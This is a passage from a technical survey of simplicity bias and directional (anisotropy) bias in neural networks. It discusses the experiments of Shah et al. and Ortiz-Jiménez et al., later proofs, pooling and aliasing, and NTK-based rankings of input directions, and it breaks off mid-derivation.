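This happens because the slab's contributions to the gradient cancel. Early in training, every score is close to zero, so every example has a positive loss and counts equally in the gradient. An example affects a unit only if it activates that unit (w·x > 0). For a unit with output weight v, a step changes the weights w by ηv times the average of y·x, counting examples that don't activate the unit as zero.

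For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is 1 for every example. All the contributions add up, and since about half of the examples switch the unit on, w₁ moves by about ηv/2 at each step. For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 in class −1, and in class +1 it is 1 and −1 equally often. The average is therefore

¼ [P(on | x₂ = 1) − P(on | x₂ = −1)]

This difference is small at the start because the slab weight is small. It shrinks further as w₁ grows, because the unit then responds the same way to all class +1 examples, whatever the sign of x₂.

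After about 4/η steps, w₁ reaches 2v. On a class +1 example, the k/2 units with positive output weights then produce a total score of (k/2)(1/√k)(2/√k) = 1. This makes the hinge loss zero, so training stops before the slab coordinate gains appreciable weight.

Shah and colleagues add that the result holds even when the classes are much closer together along the linear coordinate than along the slab. The theorem doesn't cover that case, since the gap in LSN is 2 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. But the gradient calculation explains why a narrow gap need not matter, at least early in training. Suppose x₁ is 0.1y instead of y, which makes the linear gap 0.2, and the slab weight starts at a hundredth of the length of the noise weights, as is typical in 10,000 dimensions. The average pull on w₁ shrinks in proportion to the gap, to 0.05, but the pull on w₂ is only about 0.002 because the slab's contributions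 cancel.

### What the trained networks used

The experiments covered a much wider range of networks than the theorem. These are the AUCs after randomisation:

| Dataset | Networks | Simplest feature randomised | All others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | MLPs, CNNs, GRUs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | MLPs, CNNs, GRUs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

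A GRU is a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence. The last row lists four standard image CNNs.

The score distributions supported the stricter claim. When Shah and colleagues randomised all 49 complex coordinates together, the scores of an MLP with 100 hidden units stayed essentially the same. An MLP with 2,000 hidden units also used only the linear coordinate when the data had one linear coordinate and 249 slabs.

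In the control described earlier, the networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples once the simple coordinate was removed. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the CIFAR photographs alone, so they contained nearly enough information to solve the task. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the starting weights made no difference to MLPs on synthetic data, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training. The CNN results also held for two other pairings of digits and photographs.

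The CNNs in these experiments bear directly on the later counterexamples. Those trained on synthetic data had one or two layers of 32 filters of size 7, and Shah and colleagues do not report whether they used pooling. In their standard forms, the four image CNNs all pool by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image before the final layer. So pooling doesn't by itself stop a CNN from relying on the simpler feature. Small filters can detect the curves of a 0 and the straight stroke of a 1 wherever these appear, so averaging over positions need not remove the difference between the digits.

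The MNIST-CIFAR result shows which half of the image a CNN uses, but not the shape of its decision boundary. A CNN could separate 0s from 1s with a strongly curved boundary and still produce the same result.

Extreme simplicity bias depends partly on the weights a network starts with. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference asked whether a network that started out using the complex feature would keep using it. Shah and colleagues mixed the weights of a network that already used 7-slabs with random weights, then trained the mixture on data that also contained a linear coordinate. When the trained weights made up half of the mixture or less, the final network used only the linear coordinate. When they made up more than half, it still relied to some extent on the slabs. Even a network that started with the trained weights unmixed began to use the linear coordinate as well, possibly because its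 training loss was not quite zero.

### When the simplest feature is less accurate

On noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate predicts the correct label for 95% of examples, while each of the 49 slabs does so for all of them, so a network that relied on the most predictive feature would use a slab. Shah and colleagues trained six MLPs with one or two hidden layers, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each. The best versions reached 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy, which fell to about 50% when the linear coordinate was randomised. When trained without that coordinate, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100%.

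The networks reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear coordinate allows. The extra accuracy did not come from the slabs, so the networks must have memorised many of the noisy examples individually. This complicates the usual explanation of simplicity bias, which is that a network stops learning once a simple rule has removed the loss. Here the simple rule misclassified about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and the networks still did not learn a slab.

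Averaging the outputs of several networks did not help when one feature was simplest. Shah and colleagues raised the noise to 50%, which limits the linear coordinate to 75% accuracy, and averaged up to ten networks. Accuracy stayed at 75% because all the networks made the same mistakes. When every coordinate was a 5-slab, so that no feature was simplest, separately trained networks relied on different coordinates, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

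A network that relies only on the simplest feature is also easy to fool, because an attacker can change its answer by altering that feature alone. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool a network on most inputs. On LMS-5, 99.6% of that change fell on the linear coordinate, and on MNIST-CIFAR 99.3% fell on the digit.

They then tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. They used ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, and made the gaps in the 5-slabs a third as wide. Resisting larger changes would have required the 7-slabs. The networks learned to resist small changes using only the 5-slabs, and training failed when the changes were larger. This is the most direct evidence that networks can rely on a simpler feature even when its gap is narrower, although neither feature was linear.

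"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" reports that adversarially trained CNNs still ignored the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. But its appendix lists their accuracy at about 50%, which is chance, when the CIFAR half is randomised, and that would mean they relied on the photographs. The column is probably mislabelled and shows their accuracy when the digit half is randomised.

### Objections to the wider claims

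Shah and colleagues conjectured that extreme simplicity bias also helps explain why networks trained on real data fail when conditions change. The reviewers were more sceptical of this than of the experiments. One pointed out that researchers can always construct a dataset on which a learner with a given bias will fail, so the result's importance depends on how realistic the datasets are. The same reviewer noted that the paper's definition of simplicity gives no way to measure it outside those datasets, and asked why MNIST should count as simpler than CIFAR-10. They raised their rating slightly after Shah and colleagues agreed to acknowledge that the findings apply to specific constructed datasets. Another reviewer lowered their rating because the response had not adequately addressed the overclaiming.

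The objections do not affect the finding that networks ignored usable features, but they limit how far it supports the conjecture in general. In the synthetic data, the simplest feature was also easy for an MLP or a CNN to detect, so the experiments could not show whether networks rely on features because they are geometrically simple or because they are easy to detect.

### Later proofs for two-layer networks

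Morwani and colleagues extended the theory in 2023 from LSN to a broad family of datasets whose coordinates are independent once the label is fixed. They assume that a threshold on x₁ separates the classes, with the nearest examples at γ and −γ. No other coordinate is linearly separable, but at least one of them determines the label through a nonlinear rule. The network has a single hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the weights they derive give the score

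f(x) = [ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²))

No other coordinate appears in this formula, however many useful nonlinear features the data contain.

The proof requires γ ≥ 1, which makes the gap along x₁ at least 2. In each of the other coordinates, class −1 includes the value 0 and class +1 includes both −1 and 1, so no gap there can be wider than 1. The proof works by showing that the linear rule has the largest margin, where margin means the smallest score for the correct class on any data point, with the total size of the weights fixed. The simplest rule in this setting therefore also has the largest margin, so the theorem does not support the claim that networks prefer a linear feature even when its gap is narrower.

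Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect in real photographs. They passed images through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained a small MLP on its 2,048 output values. They then identified the few directions among those values that mattered most to the MLP, and replaced either those directions or everything else with values from another image.

| Dataset | Directions identified | Ordinary accuracy | Everything else replaced | Those directions replaced |
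|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

The first dataset contains ordinary objects, and the second contains birds against land or water backgrounds. In all three datasets, a few directions account for most of the MLP's accuracy. But replacing the other directions changed the scores by 25% to 39%, so the MLPs did respond to them. This better fits the claim that networks favor a few features than the claim that they use only those features. The experiment measures how many directions a network uses, but not whether its boundary is flat.

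The earlier proofs all assumed that some flat boundary solves the task. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped that assumption for networks that start with very small weights. While all scores are close to zero, the hidden units barely affect one another. Each unit turns toward a direction v where the following function is as large or as small as possible:

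G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ ReLU(v·xᵢ)

The function compares how strongly a unit pointing along v responds to the two classes among the n training examples. Units that reach one of its extreme directions grow fastest, and the rest stay negligible. The extreme directions depend only on the data, so a wider network has more units pointing along the same few directions but no additional features.

Tsoy and Konstantinov worked this out in detail for data in four clusters, with class +1 around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and class −1 around (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates these classes. In a simulation with 4,096 hidden units, almost every one ended up pointing toward one of the four clusters. They proved that with unlimited training the network keeps only these four directions, assuming that a network with four units converges to a symmetric solution. They supported that assumption with simulations.

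"Simple" here means the network uses few distinct directions. The proof doesn't address whether networks prefer a flat boundary to a curved one, because no flat boundary was available. But it has the same basis as the LSN calculation. In both, the features that grow fastest at first are those whose contributions to the gradient add up while all examples still count equally.

### When the simple feature leaves the label undecided

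In noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate determines most labels. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) tested a case where the simple feature only narrows the possible labels. Du paired photographs from four classes (automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks) with digits. In the training images, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and a different digit appeared only with dogs and trucks. The label was the photograph's class, so each digit left two possible labels.

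Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time. For a dog with the digit 1, it predicted "cat" 99% of the time. The network had used the digit to rule out two labels and the photograph to choose between the remaining two. Overall accuracy was only 49%, but the network distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time.

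When Du instead set the label by the digit, the network classified 99.2% of mismatched pairs correctly and made almost no use of the photograph. In another dataset, a white square in one corner of a patch determined the label, and the network made no use of the digits next to it. Whether MNIST digits are the simple feature therefore depends on what they are paired with.

Du's result is compatible with extreme simplicity bias if networks are expected to ignore other features only when the simplest one is sufficient. It also suggests why the networks trained on noisy LMS-7 never learned the slabs. In Du's task, the digit leaves half of the labels to chance, so the loss stays high until the network learns something more. In noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate left only 5% of the examples wrong, few enough for the networks to memorise.

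### MNIST-CIFAR re-examined in 2026

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports networks that do use the CIFAR half of MNIST-CIFAR. These networks were trained in an unusual way, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the 2020 result.

Yunis trained four-layer MLPs, a kind of network that Shah and colleagues had tested only on synthetic data. Yunis swapped one half of the image for the same half of an image from the other class, rather than randomising it. A network that relies only on digits should get nearly every answer wrong when the digits are swapped, and its errors should not change when the photographs are swapped. The MLPs behaved this way after ordinary training.

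Yunis also examined the weights using the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of components, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is an input direction and σᵢ is the strength of the layer's response to it. In the first layer, vᵢ can be displayed as an image. After ordinary training, the two strongest components were digit detectors with little signal in the photograph half, which confirmed that the network relied on the digits.

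The photographs came into use only when Yunis blocked those components. At the end of each round of training, the method records the three strongest input directions of every layer except the last. It then resets the weights and trains again, removing the recorded directions from each update:

∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

The columns of V are all the directions recorded so far, so a new network cannot learn along any direction that an earlier network relied on most. Over as many as 50 rounds, the networks relied first on whole digits, then on finer and finer curves, and eventually on the photographs. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced error rates above 60%.

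Yunis acknowledges that by then the method had removed most of the usable digit signal, so the experiment resembles the 2020 control in which Shah and colleagues deleted the simple coordinate and found that networks learned the complex ones. It supports the claim that ordinary training makes networks use only the digit, and extends that claim to MLPs on this dataset. It also shows that the preference comes from training, since the same architecture can learn to use the photographs. Less drastic changes did not work. Networks trained with Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker components a larger share of each update, still ignored the photographs.

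A network's hidden layers can carry information about a feature even when its answers don't depend on that feature. Yunis trained a linear classifier to tell automobiles from trucks using the middle layers of five networks together. Its accuracy was 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late ones, where chance is 50%. The late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, so the improvement is not well established. But the early networks clearly retained some information that did not affect their answers.

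Tsoy and Konstantinov found something similar in a ResNet-18 trained on a version of MNIST-CIFAR with ten classes. A linear classifier trained on its last layer identified the digit about 99% of the time and the photograph at most about 45% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same network trained on photographs alone reached about 90%. With a mild penalty on large weights, the classifier's accuracy on photographs fell by about 8 points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. Without the penalty it did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times larger. The last layer still contained information about the photographs, but it had become very weak relative to the information about the digits.

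## 2020: convolutional networks fail on some linearly separable data

In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained CNNs on data containing one simple feature and noise, without the complex features that Shah and colleagues included in their experiments the same year. A flat boundary separated the two classes perfectly, and a plain linear classifier always found it. Large CNNs often failed to, depending on the direction in input space along which the classes differed.

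### A dataset with one useful direction

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a family of datasets called D(v), one for each direction v. Every example has the form

x = εyv + w, with w drawn from N(0, σ²(I − vvᵀ))

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and v is a vector of length 1. The signal εyv shifts each example a distance ε along v, in the direction given by the sign of y. The noise w is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v, and zero along v. So v·x = εy, and thresholding v·x at zero gives the right label for every example, however large σ is.

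With ε and σ fixed, any two of these datasets are rotated copies of each other. Each has a gap of 2ε and needs a boundary with one linear piece, so counting linear pieces can't distinguish them. The symmetry argument in the first section implies that an MLP trained by plain gradient descent should do equally well on all of them. If a CNN does better on some than on others, it must be because the CNN treats directions differently.

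The main experiments used 32 by 32 greyscale images with ε = 1 and σ = 3, so the signal has length 1. The noise has 1,023 independent components of typical size 3, which gives it a length of about 3√1023 ≈ 96. A single image looks like static, and a classifier can find v only by comparing many images.

With 10,000 training examples, a linear classifier has to find the flat boundary that separates the classes in D(v). In 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can usually fit random labels on only about 2,000 points, so it can't separate 10,000 examples using accidental patterns in the noise. A large CNN can fit even random labels, so it can fit D(v) either with the flat boundary or by memorising noise.

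### Accuracy depends on the direction

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used wave patterns from the two-dimensional Fourier basis as v. These range from uniform brightness, through broad stripes, to brightness that alternates from one pixel to the next. On each dataset they trained LeNet, a small CNN from the 1990s, and the deeper VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

All the networks except LeNet classified nearly 100% of their training examples correctly. On new examples they did well for some wave patterns and badly for others, and the frequencies they did well on varied by network. DenseNet-121 generalised for only a few. Logistic regression, which trains a single linear layer, made no errors in any direction or at any noise level.

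The deeper CNNs also generalised in every direction when there was no noise, so they could represent the rule. Their accuracy fell as the noise grew and there were more ways to fit the training set by accident. LeNet failed in a few directions even without noise. Direction also affected training speed. With σ reduced to 0.5, the networks still needed many more training steps for some wave patterns than for others.

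When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose v at random instead, the two CNNs they tested performed about the same on most of the datasets. So the random rotation that Shah and colleagues applied to their synthetic data would probably have hidden the effect.

In an anonymous review, FlyScholarsCS (2021) complained that it isn't always clear what kind of boundary the failing networks learned, since a network might have found a flat boundary tilted away from the right one. The training set is large enough to rule this out for any network that combined near-perfect training accuracy with chance-level test accuracy. A flat boundary that does no better than chance on new images makes no use of v, so it could not have fitted 10,000 examples. Such a network must have learned a curved or jagged boundary, although a flat one would have fitted the same examples.

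Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed all the pooling layers. Accuracy improved and became roughly equal across frequencies. Removing pooling increases what a network can represent, so the size of these CNNs can't be the whole reason they overfitted. The experiment doesn't show whether the same problem affects networks that shrink the image by moving their filters several pixels at a time instead of pooling, a question raised by one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers.

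### How pooling loses information

Suppose pooling replaces each pair of neighbours in a signal of eight numbers with their average, leaving four numbers. This multiplies the amplitude of a wave that completes k cycles across the signal by cos(πk/8), so it weakens fast waves more than slow ones.

Pooling also makes some different waves indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. Its four outputs can't represent as many frequencies as its eight inputs, so a wave with three cycles and a wave with one cycle both come out with one cycle. If the label depends on the three-cycle wave, noise in the one-cycle wave is added to that signal.

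For a signal of length D, with pooling that keeps one value in S, let M = D/S be the length of the output. Write x̂ for the Fourier coefficients of the input and m̂ for the factors by which averaging scales them. The output coefficient at frequency t is

ẑ(t) = (1/√S) Σₖ m̂(t + kM) x̂(t + kM), for k = 0, …, S − 1

where positions beyond D wrap around to the start. Each output coefficient is thus a sum of S input coefficients, and only one of them carries the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that if the label lies along frequency ℓ, no classifier that sees only the pooled signal can exceed an accuracy of

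1 − Q(√2 εγ(ℓ) / 2σ), where γ²(ℓ) = S|m̂(ℓ)|² / Σₖ |m̂(ℓ + kM)|², for k = 1, …, S − 1

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The ratio γ² compares what survives of the signal with what survives of the noise that pooling mixes into it. (The appendix restates the theorem without the √2, but the proof there ends with it.)

In the eight-number example, S = 2, M = 4 and |m̂(k)|² = cos²(πk/8). For frequency 1, the surviving signal is |m̂(1)|² = 0.854 and the interfering term is |m̂(5)|² = 0.146, where position 5 is the three-cycle wave because 5 and 8 − 5 describe the same real wave. Therefore γ² = 2 × 0.854/0.146 ≈ 11.7. With ε = σ = 1, the argument of Q is 2.41, and the best possible accuracy is about 99%. For frequency 3, the two terms swap, γ² falls to 0.34, the argument of Q is 0.41, and the best possible accuracy is about 66%.

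| Cycles in the signal wave | Amplitude left after averaging | Interfering wave | γ² | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4 cycles | infinite | 100% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 3 cycles | 11.7 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 cycles, shifted | 2.0 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1 cycle | 0.34 | 66% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 cycles | 0 | 50% |

A linear rule applied before pooling gets 100% in every row. The last row is the eight-number version of the three-pixel case in the first section, where averaging completely cancelled an alternating pattern.

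The theorem applies when pooling acts directly on the input. In a CNN, a convolutional layer usually comes first, and its filters could strengthen the three-cycle wave and remove the one-cycle wave before pooling mixes them. The network can then avoid the loss if training finds the right filters.

### How pooling slows learning

To study whether training finds those filters, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a linear model that works directly on Fourier coefficients:

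f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights φ stand for a stack of convolutional layers, which can scale each frequency separately. The fixed factors m stand for averaging, the matrix A adds up the frequencies that pooling makes indistinguishable, and θ is the final layer. The data have equal noise in all directions, including the one that carries the signal. The model can undo the effect of pooling by setting φ(ℓ) = 1/m(ℓ) and every other entry of φ to zero, so its best possible accuracy is the same for every ℓ.

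Gradient descent doesn't reach that solution equally fast for every ℓ. With the squared loss (y − f(x))², the average curvature of the loss along φ(t), taken over the data and over random weights, is proportional to

m(t)²σ² if t carries only noise, and m(ℓ)²(σ² + ε²) for the signal frequency

Curvature matters because it limits the step size. A step that is too long for the most sharply curved direction overshoots and makes the loss oscillate, so the frequency that pooling weakens least sets the limit for all of them. In a direction with low curvature, steps of that size make slow progress. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues summarise this with the ratio

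ζ(ℓ) = ε²m(ℓ)² / (σ² max m²)

and expect fast learning when it is much larger than 1. In the eight-number example with ε = σ = 1, it is 0.85 for frequency 1 and 0.15 for frequency 3. With σ = 3, as in the main experiments, both values are nine times smaller. A large network can then fit its training examples through the noise before it has learned much about the signal, and once the loss is close to zero it has little reason to change.

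FlyScholarsCS asked which of these two effects explains the failures. For ResNet-18, the sample-size experiments suggest that the failures at 10,000 examples came from what the network learned first, not from lost information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that with enough training examples, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly whichever direction carried the label. If pooling had destroyed the signal, more data would not have restored it.

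Theories that model convolutional networks as kernels, which are fixed measures of similarity between inputs, also attribute a preference for some frequencies to pooling. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) shows that a convolutional kernel without pooling weights all frequencies equally, while one that averages over the whole image keeps only frequency zero. According to *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021), local averaging favours functions that change little when the image shifts slightly. This bias is useful for photographs, because an object's label doesn't depend on its exact position.

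### Finding the favoured directions without training

Nothing guarantees that waves are the right set of directions to test, and training a network on every candidate direction would be very slow. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore looked for a way to rank directions from the architecture alone. They call the ranked directions neural anisotropy directions, or NADs. The first NADs are those along which a network most readily separates data. The method has four steps:

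1. Draw random weights from the distribution used to start training.
2. At some fixed input x, compute the input gradient g = ∇ₓf(x), which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes.
3. Repeat for many draws, and average the outer products ggᵀ. The result is the gradient covariance, C = E[ggᵀ].
4. Compute the eigenvectors of C, and sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

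The number vᵀCv is the average, over random weights, of the squared slope of the score along v. The first eigenvector is the direction where this average is largest.

The three-pixel network from the first section has the gradient ½(θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂). If the two weights are independent with variance 1, C is one quarter of the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with eigenvalues 3/4, 1/4 and 0. These eigenvectors are the network's NADs, and the last one is the pattern it cannot respond to.

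For full-sized networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated C by sampling. Exact gradients gave no meaningful results, so they changed each pixel by 100 in both directions and divided the difference in the score by 200, which gives an average slope over a long distance. They suspect that such large steps reveal the function's coarse shape and hide small local fluctuations, but they left the question to later research.

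The resulting patterns differ so much between architectures that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call them a signature. Each of ResNet-18's first NADs combines many separate frequencies, which appear as a comb of spikes in a Fourier plot. DenseNet-121's directions are not ordered from low frequency to high. CNNs therefore do not consistently prefer low frequencies, even though simple averaging favours them.

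### Why the calculation should predict learning

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues connect C to learning through the smallest possible classification task, which has two inputs, x and x + v, with opposite labels. A network separates this pair confidently if the squared difference between its scores for the two inputs is large. For a short step v, that square is approximately q(v) = (v·∇ₓf(x))².

Consider first how many random networks already separate the pair. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity can't often be much larger than its average, so for any threshold η

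P(q(v) ≥ η) ≤ vᵀCv / η

If vᵀCv is 0.01 and the threshold is 1, at most 1% of random networks pass the threshold, so solutions that use v are rare among the networks training might start from.

The speed of training gives a second argument. Gradient descent can raise q(v) quickly only if q(v) is sensitive to the weights. Let B be the matrix of mixed derivatives of the score, which records how changes in the weights alter its slope in each input direction. Then

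E‖∇_θ q(v)‖ ≤ 2 √(vᵀCv) √(E‖Bv‖²)

A small vᵀCv again limits what is possible, unless a large second factor compensates. In principle B could rank the directions differently from C, but for most networks their rankings were surprisingly similar. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used C because its estimates are more stable. In the linear model of pooling, the rankings agree exactly, and both follow m², as the curvature does.

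Because both inequalities are upper bounds, a small eigenvalue implies that few random networks respond strongly along v, but a large one does not imply that many do. If vᵀCv is 2 and the threshold is 1, the first bound on the probability is 200%, which rules nothing out. A few random networks with very steep slopes could produce the same average as many with moderate ones. The argument also concerns two nearby points and untrained weights, whereas the question is what a network has learned after many passes through thousands of examples.

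Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found stronger support by repeating the D(v) experiment with v taken from each network's own NADs. Test accuracy fell steadily from the first NADs to the last, which it had not done from low to high frequency. It fell earlier and more sharply in networks whose eigenvalues shrank faster. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of these networks at classifying photographs, had the strongest bias on this simple task. An MLP with three hidden layers of 500 units generalised perfectly in every direction.

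When the noise was low enough for LeNet and ResNet-18 to reach almost 100% test accuracy for every direction, both networks still took much longer to reduce the training loss if the label depended on a late NAD. They also needed more training examples in those cases.

The meaning of a large eigenvalue depends on the task. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2025) adapts the method to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images by gradually removing the noise. Such a network outputs a direction in image space at every point, so the paper averages the outer product of the output rather than of the input gradient. By Markov's inequality, the favoured directions are then those with the smallest eigenvalues. A strong average output along v means that the implied probability changes sharply along v, as it does when a step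 leads away from plausible images. In the paper's experiments, a widely used convolutional diffusion model had particular trouble with data that varied only along a low-frequency pattern, contrary to the usual expectation that networks learn low frequencies most easily.

### Two tests on photographs

D(v) is an artificial dataset, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also ran two experiments on CIFAR-10.

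In the first experiment, the researchers added a feature to every training image by replacing the image's component along a chosen NAD with +ε or −ε, depending on its class, with ε = 0.05. One direction can distinguish two classes, so ten classes need five directions, which they obtained by using two neighbouring NADs in the three colour channels. Spread evenly over 1,024 pixels, a vector of length 0.05 amounts to only about 0.0016 per pixel, but the feature makes the training set linearly separable. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which lack the added feature.

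When the feature lay along the first NADs, test accuracy was very low, so the network had relied on the feature and learned little about the photographs. When it lay along the last NADs, the network classified ordinary images almost as well as it would have without the planted feature. It had learned the complicated rule for recognising objects, although a linear rule would have fitted every training image. This is close to a direct counterexample to the simplicity-bias conjecture. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues made the comparison cleaner in 2021 by putting D(v) in a separate channel next to the photograph.

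Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that NADs determine which of CIFAR-10's own features a CNN uses. A NeurIPS reviewer disputed this. The reviewer accepted that networks detect a planted linear feature in some directions and miss it in others, but expected the same result if synthetic clusters replaced the photographs. If so, the experiment is evidence about ResNet-18 but not about CIFAR-10. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the finding about planted features, which is the one that bears on the conjecture.

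The second experiment addresses CIFAR-10 itself. Let U be the matrix whose columns are a network's NADs, and transform every training and test image by

x′ = U flip(Uᵀx)

This transformation expresses the image in terms of the NADs, reverses the order of the components and converts the result back into pixels, so the component along the first NAD moves to the last and vice versa. It preserves all distances and angles, so it destroys no information. The CNNs fitted both training sets with roughly zero error, but their test accuracy was much lower on the reversed images.

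Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers have gradually arrived at architectures whose favoured directions match the useful features of photographs. FlyScholarsCS pointed out that reversing the components also scrambles the spatial structure that sliding filters exploit. In an ordinary photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, and the same edge or texture can appear at any position. A CNN could therefore do badly on reversed images even if its NADs played no part. FlyScholarsCS proposed a control that swaps only directions with similar eigenvalues, which would also scramble the spatial structure but leave the useful features along equally favoured directions. Without that control, the lower accuracy can't be attributed to NADs alone.

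The reviewer who disputed the first experiment raised their rating after the authors replied, but was still not convinced that the performance of current networks depends on NADs. Other reviewers wanted results on more than one dataset of photographs. The size of C is an obstacle to this, because it has one row and one column for every input value. For a single-channel image of 256 by 256 pixels, C would have about 4.3 billion entries.

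### An explanation from kernel theory, and its limits

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, derived a similar ranking from the neural tangent kernel. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇_θ f_θ₀(x)

This model is linear in the weights, though not in the input. Training it is equivalent to using the kernel Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f_θ₀(x)·∇_θ f_θ₀(x′), and kernel theory can estimate how hard a given rule g is to learn. The estimate uses the alignment between the rule and the kernel,

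α(g) = E[g(x) Θ(x, x′) g(x′)] = ‖E[g(x) ∇_θ f_θ₀(x)]‖²

Now let the rule be linear, g(x) = u·x, and let the inputs be standard Gaussian. For such inputs, a result called Stein's lemma turns an average of x times a function into an average of the function's derivative. Applied here, it gives

α(g) = ‖E[B] u‖²

where B is again the matrix of mixed derivatives, averaged this time over inputs. The linear rules that suit the kernel best are those along the leading singular vectors of this averaged matrix. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had proposed mixed derivatives in 2020 as the alternative to C, on the strength of the two-point argument. The kernel calculation arrives at them from a standard theory of how hard a rule is to learn.

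This argument is also one-sided. Kernel theory guarantees good generalisation for rules with a small norm, a measure of complexity specific to the kernel. Low alignment implies a large norm, but a rule with high alignment can still have a large norm. The guarantee also applies only to the linear approximation, which becomes exact for certain infinitely wide networks but is rough for the networks people use.

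Experiments supported the ranking. On D(v) with ε = σ = 1 and 10,000 training examples, CNNs did better along directions with high predicted alignment than along those with low alignment. But they did far better than their linear approximations, even though the researchers had chosen these tasks to suit the approximations. When CIFAR-10 images were labelled according to the kernel's eigenfunctions, the approximations usually did better than the networks. The kernel can therefore be used to predict which of two tasks will be harder for a network, but not how well the network will do on either.

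One reason is that the kernel changes during training. The researchers divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and measured how much of the labelling the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors could capture. This share rose from 22.7% at the start of training to 96.7% at the end for ResNet-18, and from 26.0% to 63.6% for an MLP. The kernel became more aligned mostly with the rule the network was learning, while its relative alignment with other rules hardly changed. This change made networks fit their training data much faster. On tasks poorly suited to the initial kernel, it also made them generalise worse, because the kernel adapted to the training labels within a few passes through the data.

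The doctoral thesis *The inductive bias of deep learning* (Ortiz Jimenez, 2023) concludes that the approximation works best when the trained weights stay close to their starting values. C describes a network before it has seen any data, so the same question arises of whether it still applies once training has changed the weights. Movahedi and colleagues later renamed C the average geometry and tracked it through training.

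## 2021: convolutional networks choose a complex rule over a linear one

The D(v) datasets contain one useful feature and a lot of noise, so a CNN that misses the feature can only memorise its training examples. A test of the simplicity-bias conjecture also needs a complex rule that works. In 2021, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a linear feature to photographs as an extra channel, so that a network could classify each example by either the linear feature or the photograph. When the linear feature lay along a direction to which the CNNs respond weakly, they learned to classify the photographs and barely used it. An MLP used the linear feature whatever its direction.

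The same paper includes a simpler experiment with two linear features, which shows that direction can change a CNN's boundary even when the competing rules are equally simple.

### Two linear features

Each input in the simpler experiment had two channels, and each channel contained a feature that let a flat boundary separate the classes. Feature a had a margin of 1, so every example lay at distance 1 from the boundary on that feature. Feature b had a margin of 0.5. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues changed the input directions of the two features and compared the boundaries the networks learned.

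We can plot each example by its position along the two features, which puts class A at (1, 0.5) and class B at (−1, −0.5). A network that uses only feature a has a vertical boundary in this plot, one that uses only feature b has a horizontal boundary, and one that uses both has a slanted boundary. All three are straight lines, so the conjecture does not predict which one a network will learn.

The theory of linear classifiers does make a prediction. If we ignore the noise, the maximum-margin separator for these points is

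f = 0.8a + 0.4b

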